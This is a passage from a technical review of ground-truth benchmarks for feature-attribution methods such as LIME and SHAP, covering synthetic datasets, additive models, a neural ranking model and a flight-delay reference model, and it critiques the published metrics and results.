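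The default data also break the assumption that the features are independent. They are independent within each cluster, but each cluster is centred at 6 on its own feature and at 0 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1. An instance with x_1 near 6 is therefore almost certainly in the first cluster, so its x_2 is near 0.

As a result, a model may have to use x_1 to recognise the first cluster even if x_1 has no influence on the labels inside it. A zero score for x_1 is right for the slope question, because a small change doesn't move the instance to another cluster. It can be wrong for the contribution question, because replacing x_1 with its average would make the instance look like part of another cluster. Akhavan Rahnama makes a related criticism of a two-feature version with four clusters, where the answer for one cluster leaves out a feature that the nearest decision boundary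 depends on.

### Ground truth from a formula

Guidotti's Seneca-RC, published in 2021, uses the derivative of the labelling formula as ground truth, taken at the point on the model's decision boundary nearest the instance. When the formula is curved, the ground truth varies between instances. Suppose the label depends on whether x_1² + x_2² is greater than 1, and the model has learned this exactly. For the instance (3, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), where the derivative is (2, 0). For (0, 3), the ground truth is (0, 2).

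The derivative of a linear formula, such as the earlier example 2x_0 − x_1, is constant. Akhavan Rahnama prints it as (1, −1), but it should be (2, −1). This error matters for a ranking test because the printed values make the two features equally important.

A constant answer can also be correct for identifying relevant features but not for giving their slopes. In Orange Skin, a synthetic dataset by Jianbo Chen and colleagues, the label depends on the squares of four of the ten features. The same four features are relevant for every instance, so a constant list of them is correct. But the slope of x_1² is 2x_1, which changes sign at zero, so no constant list of slopes could be correct.

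Carmichael and Scheirer object that derivatives are misleading as a reference for methods that report contributions. For example, if a feature's term is 4x − x², then at x = 3 it adds 3 to the output, although its slope there is −2. An explanation that correctly reported a positive contribution would be marked as having the wrong sign if it were compared with the derivative. The same objection applies to comparing SHAP with weights.

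### Richer models with readable contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer instead read contributions from models of the form

F(x) = f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m

where each term f_j is a function of one or more features. A term can be curved, or even a small neural network, but its value for an instance is still easy to calculate. Logistic regression fits this description if F is the log odds and each term is w_j x_j.

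A term that involves two features doesn't have a separate contribution for each. If a model contains x_1x_2, the test adds the explanation's scores for x_1 and x_2 and compares the total with the value of the term. If the model also contains x_2x_3, the test compares the total for all three features with the sum of both terms. The more features a model combines, the less the test can check. If one term used every feature, any explanation with the right total would get a perfect score, so Carmichael and Scheirer also measure how closely the groups of features match.

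The explanations are converted into contributions before they are scored. For LIME, the rescaling of the data is reversed, and the coefficients are then multiplied by the feature values. SHAP values are measured from the average, so the average value of the model's true contributions is added back.

The first test used 2,000 random formulas with features spread evenly between −1 and 1. All the methods became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew, and SHAP did best overall. The comparison isn't entirely even, because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%. LIME appeared to improve with more features only because the harder formulas, which it failed to explain, were left out of its average.

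They also trained models on real data. Besides HELOC, the cosine distances for LIME and SHAP were:

| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Additive neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Additive neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Convolutional neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

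SHAP's success is as predictable as the gradient's in OpenXAI, because on an additive model, the exact interventional SHAP values for each group add up to the group's terms minus their average. The test adds that average back, which gives the group's true contribution, so any remaining error comes from sampling or the software.

LIME's conversion can fail even if its slopes are exact. For example, the model x_1² + 2x_2 has slopes of 6 and 2 at the instance (3, 2). The second row below moves a constant from one term to the other, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

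| Terms of the model | True contributions | Slope times value | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1² and 2x_2 | (9, 4) | (18, 4) | 0.02 |
| x_1² − 10 and 2x_2 + 10 | (−1, 14) | (18, 4) | 0.85 |

SHAP would score a perfect 0 in both rows because the test supplies it, but not LIME, with the averages of the true terms, including the constants. Constants like these could account for some of LIME's large errors on the real datasets, and centring the true contributions would remove the constants from the test.

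### Ranking search results

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues applied the idea to a model that ranks search results. The model has a small neural network for each feature and adds the networks' outputs to get a document's score, so the individual outputs serve as the reference.

They used a Yahoo dataset, cut from 700 features to 100, and explained the documents that the model ranked second and tenth for each of 20 queries. Their main measure, Overlap AUC, counts how many top features the explanation shares with the reference for different list lengths. For second-ranked documents, the results were:

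| Method | Overlap AUC over five sample sizes |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.85–1.93 |
| LIME, official software | 1.92–1.95 |
| SHAP | 1.96 |
| New LIME variant with Gaussian sampling | 2.36–2.44 |
| New LIME variant with Latin hypercube sampling | 2.34–2.46 |

By the printed definition, random explanations of 100 features should score about 50, so the numbers are only useful for comparing methods. The new variants skip LIME's bins and feature selection, and explain whether a document scores above a cut-off instead of the score itself. Most methods scored about 0.2 on a second measure, rank-biased overlap, and so did the random baseline.

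SHAP's near-random result is hard to reconcile with its almost perfect scores on Carmichael and Scheirer's additive networks. Sampling error is probably not the cause, since SHAP scored 1.96 with both 500 and 5,000 samples. One clue is that the ten features that appeared most often in SHAP's top ten included six of LIME's ten but none of the reference's.

Two methods that agree this well are probably not both producing noise. They may be measuring from a different comparison point than the reference. The reference includes the constant that each small network adds to every document. A mismatch in column order could also produce the same pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence that SHAP fails on ranking models.

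### A reference from a second model

Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, tested explanations of a model whose feature contributions can't be read directly. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict delays in a dataset of 180,000 synthetic flights that imitate European flight records from 2019.

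The reference comes from a second model, AddCBR, which predicts a flight's delay by averaging the delays of the three most similar flights. It then divides the prediction among the features in proportion to v_j x_j, where v_j is the feature's overall importance in XGBoost. The two models have similar average errors, 0.152 minutes for XGBoost and 0.167 for AddCBR.

Similar predictions don't mean that the models use the features in the same way, so if SHAP disagrees with AddCBR, either of them could be misdescribing XGBoost.

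The formula for dividing up the prediction is also less reliable than w_j x_j in a linear model. Suppose two equally important features both equal 30 minutes and the predicted delay is 10 minutes, so each feature gets 5. If someone records the first feature in seconds, its value becomes 1,800 and its share rises to about 9.8. In a linear model, the weight would shrink to compensate, but changing a feature's units doesn't normally affect its importance in a decision tree.

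Islam and colleagues compared rankings using nDCG, a score that is higher when a method puts the reference's most important features near the top. SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844, but random rankings can also score high. If relevance falls evenly from the first of 42 features to the last, a random order averages about 0.83, so the published averages would be only slightly better than chance. However, SHAP and AddCBR do agree on the top five continuous features over the whole dataset.

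Another of their experiments doesn't depend on AddCBR. They multiplied one feature at a time by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and recorded how much XGBoost's prediction changed. Over all flights, the average change was 27.0% for SHAP's top five features and 16.0% for its bottom five, compared with 20.8% and 18.2% for LIME. This tests XGBoost itself, but doubling a feature in a linear model changes the output by exactly w_j x_j, so the experiment would favour methods that measure contributions from zero over methods that measure slopes.
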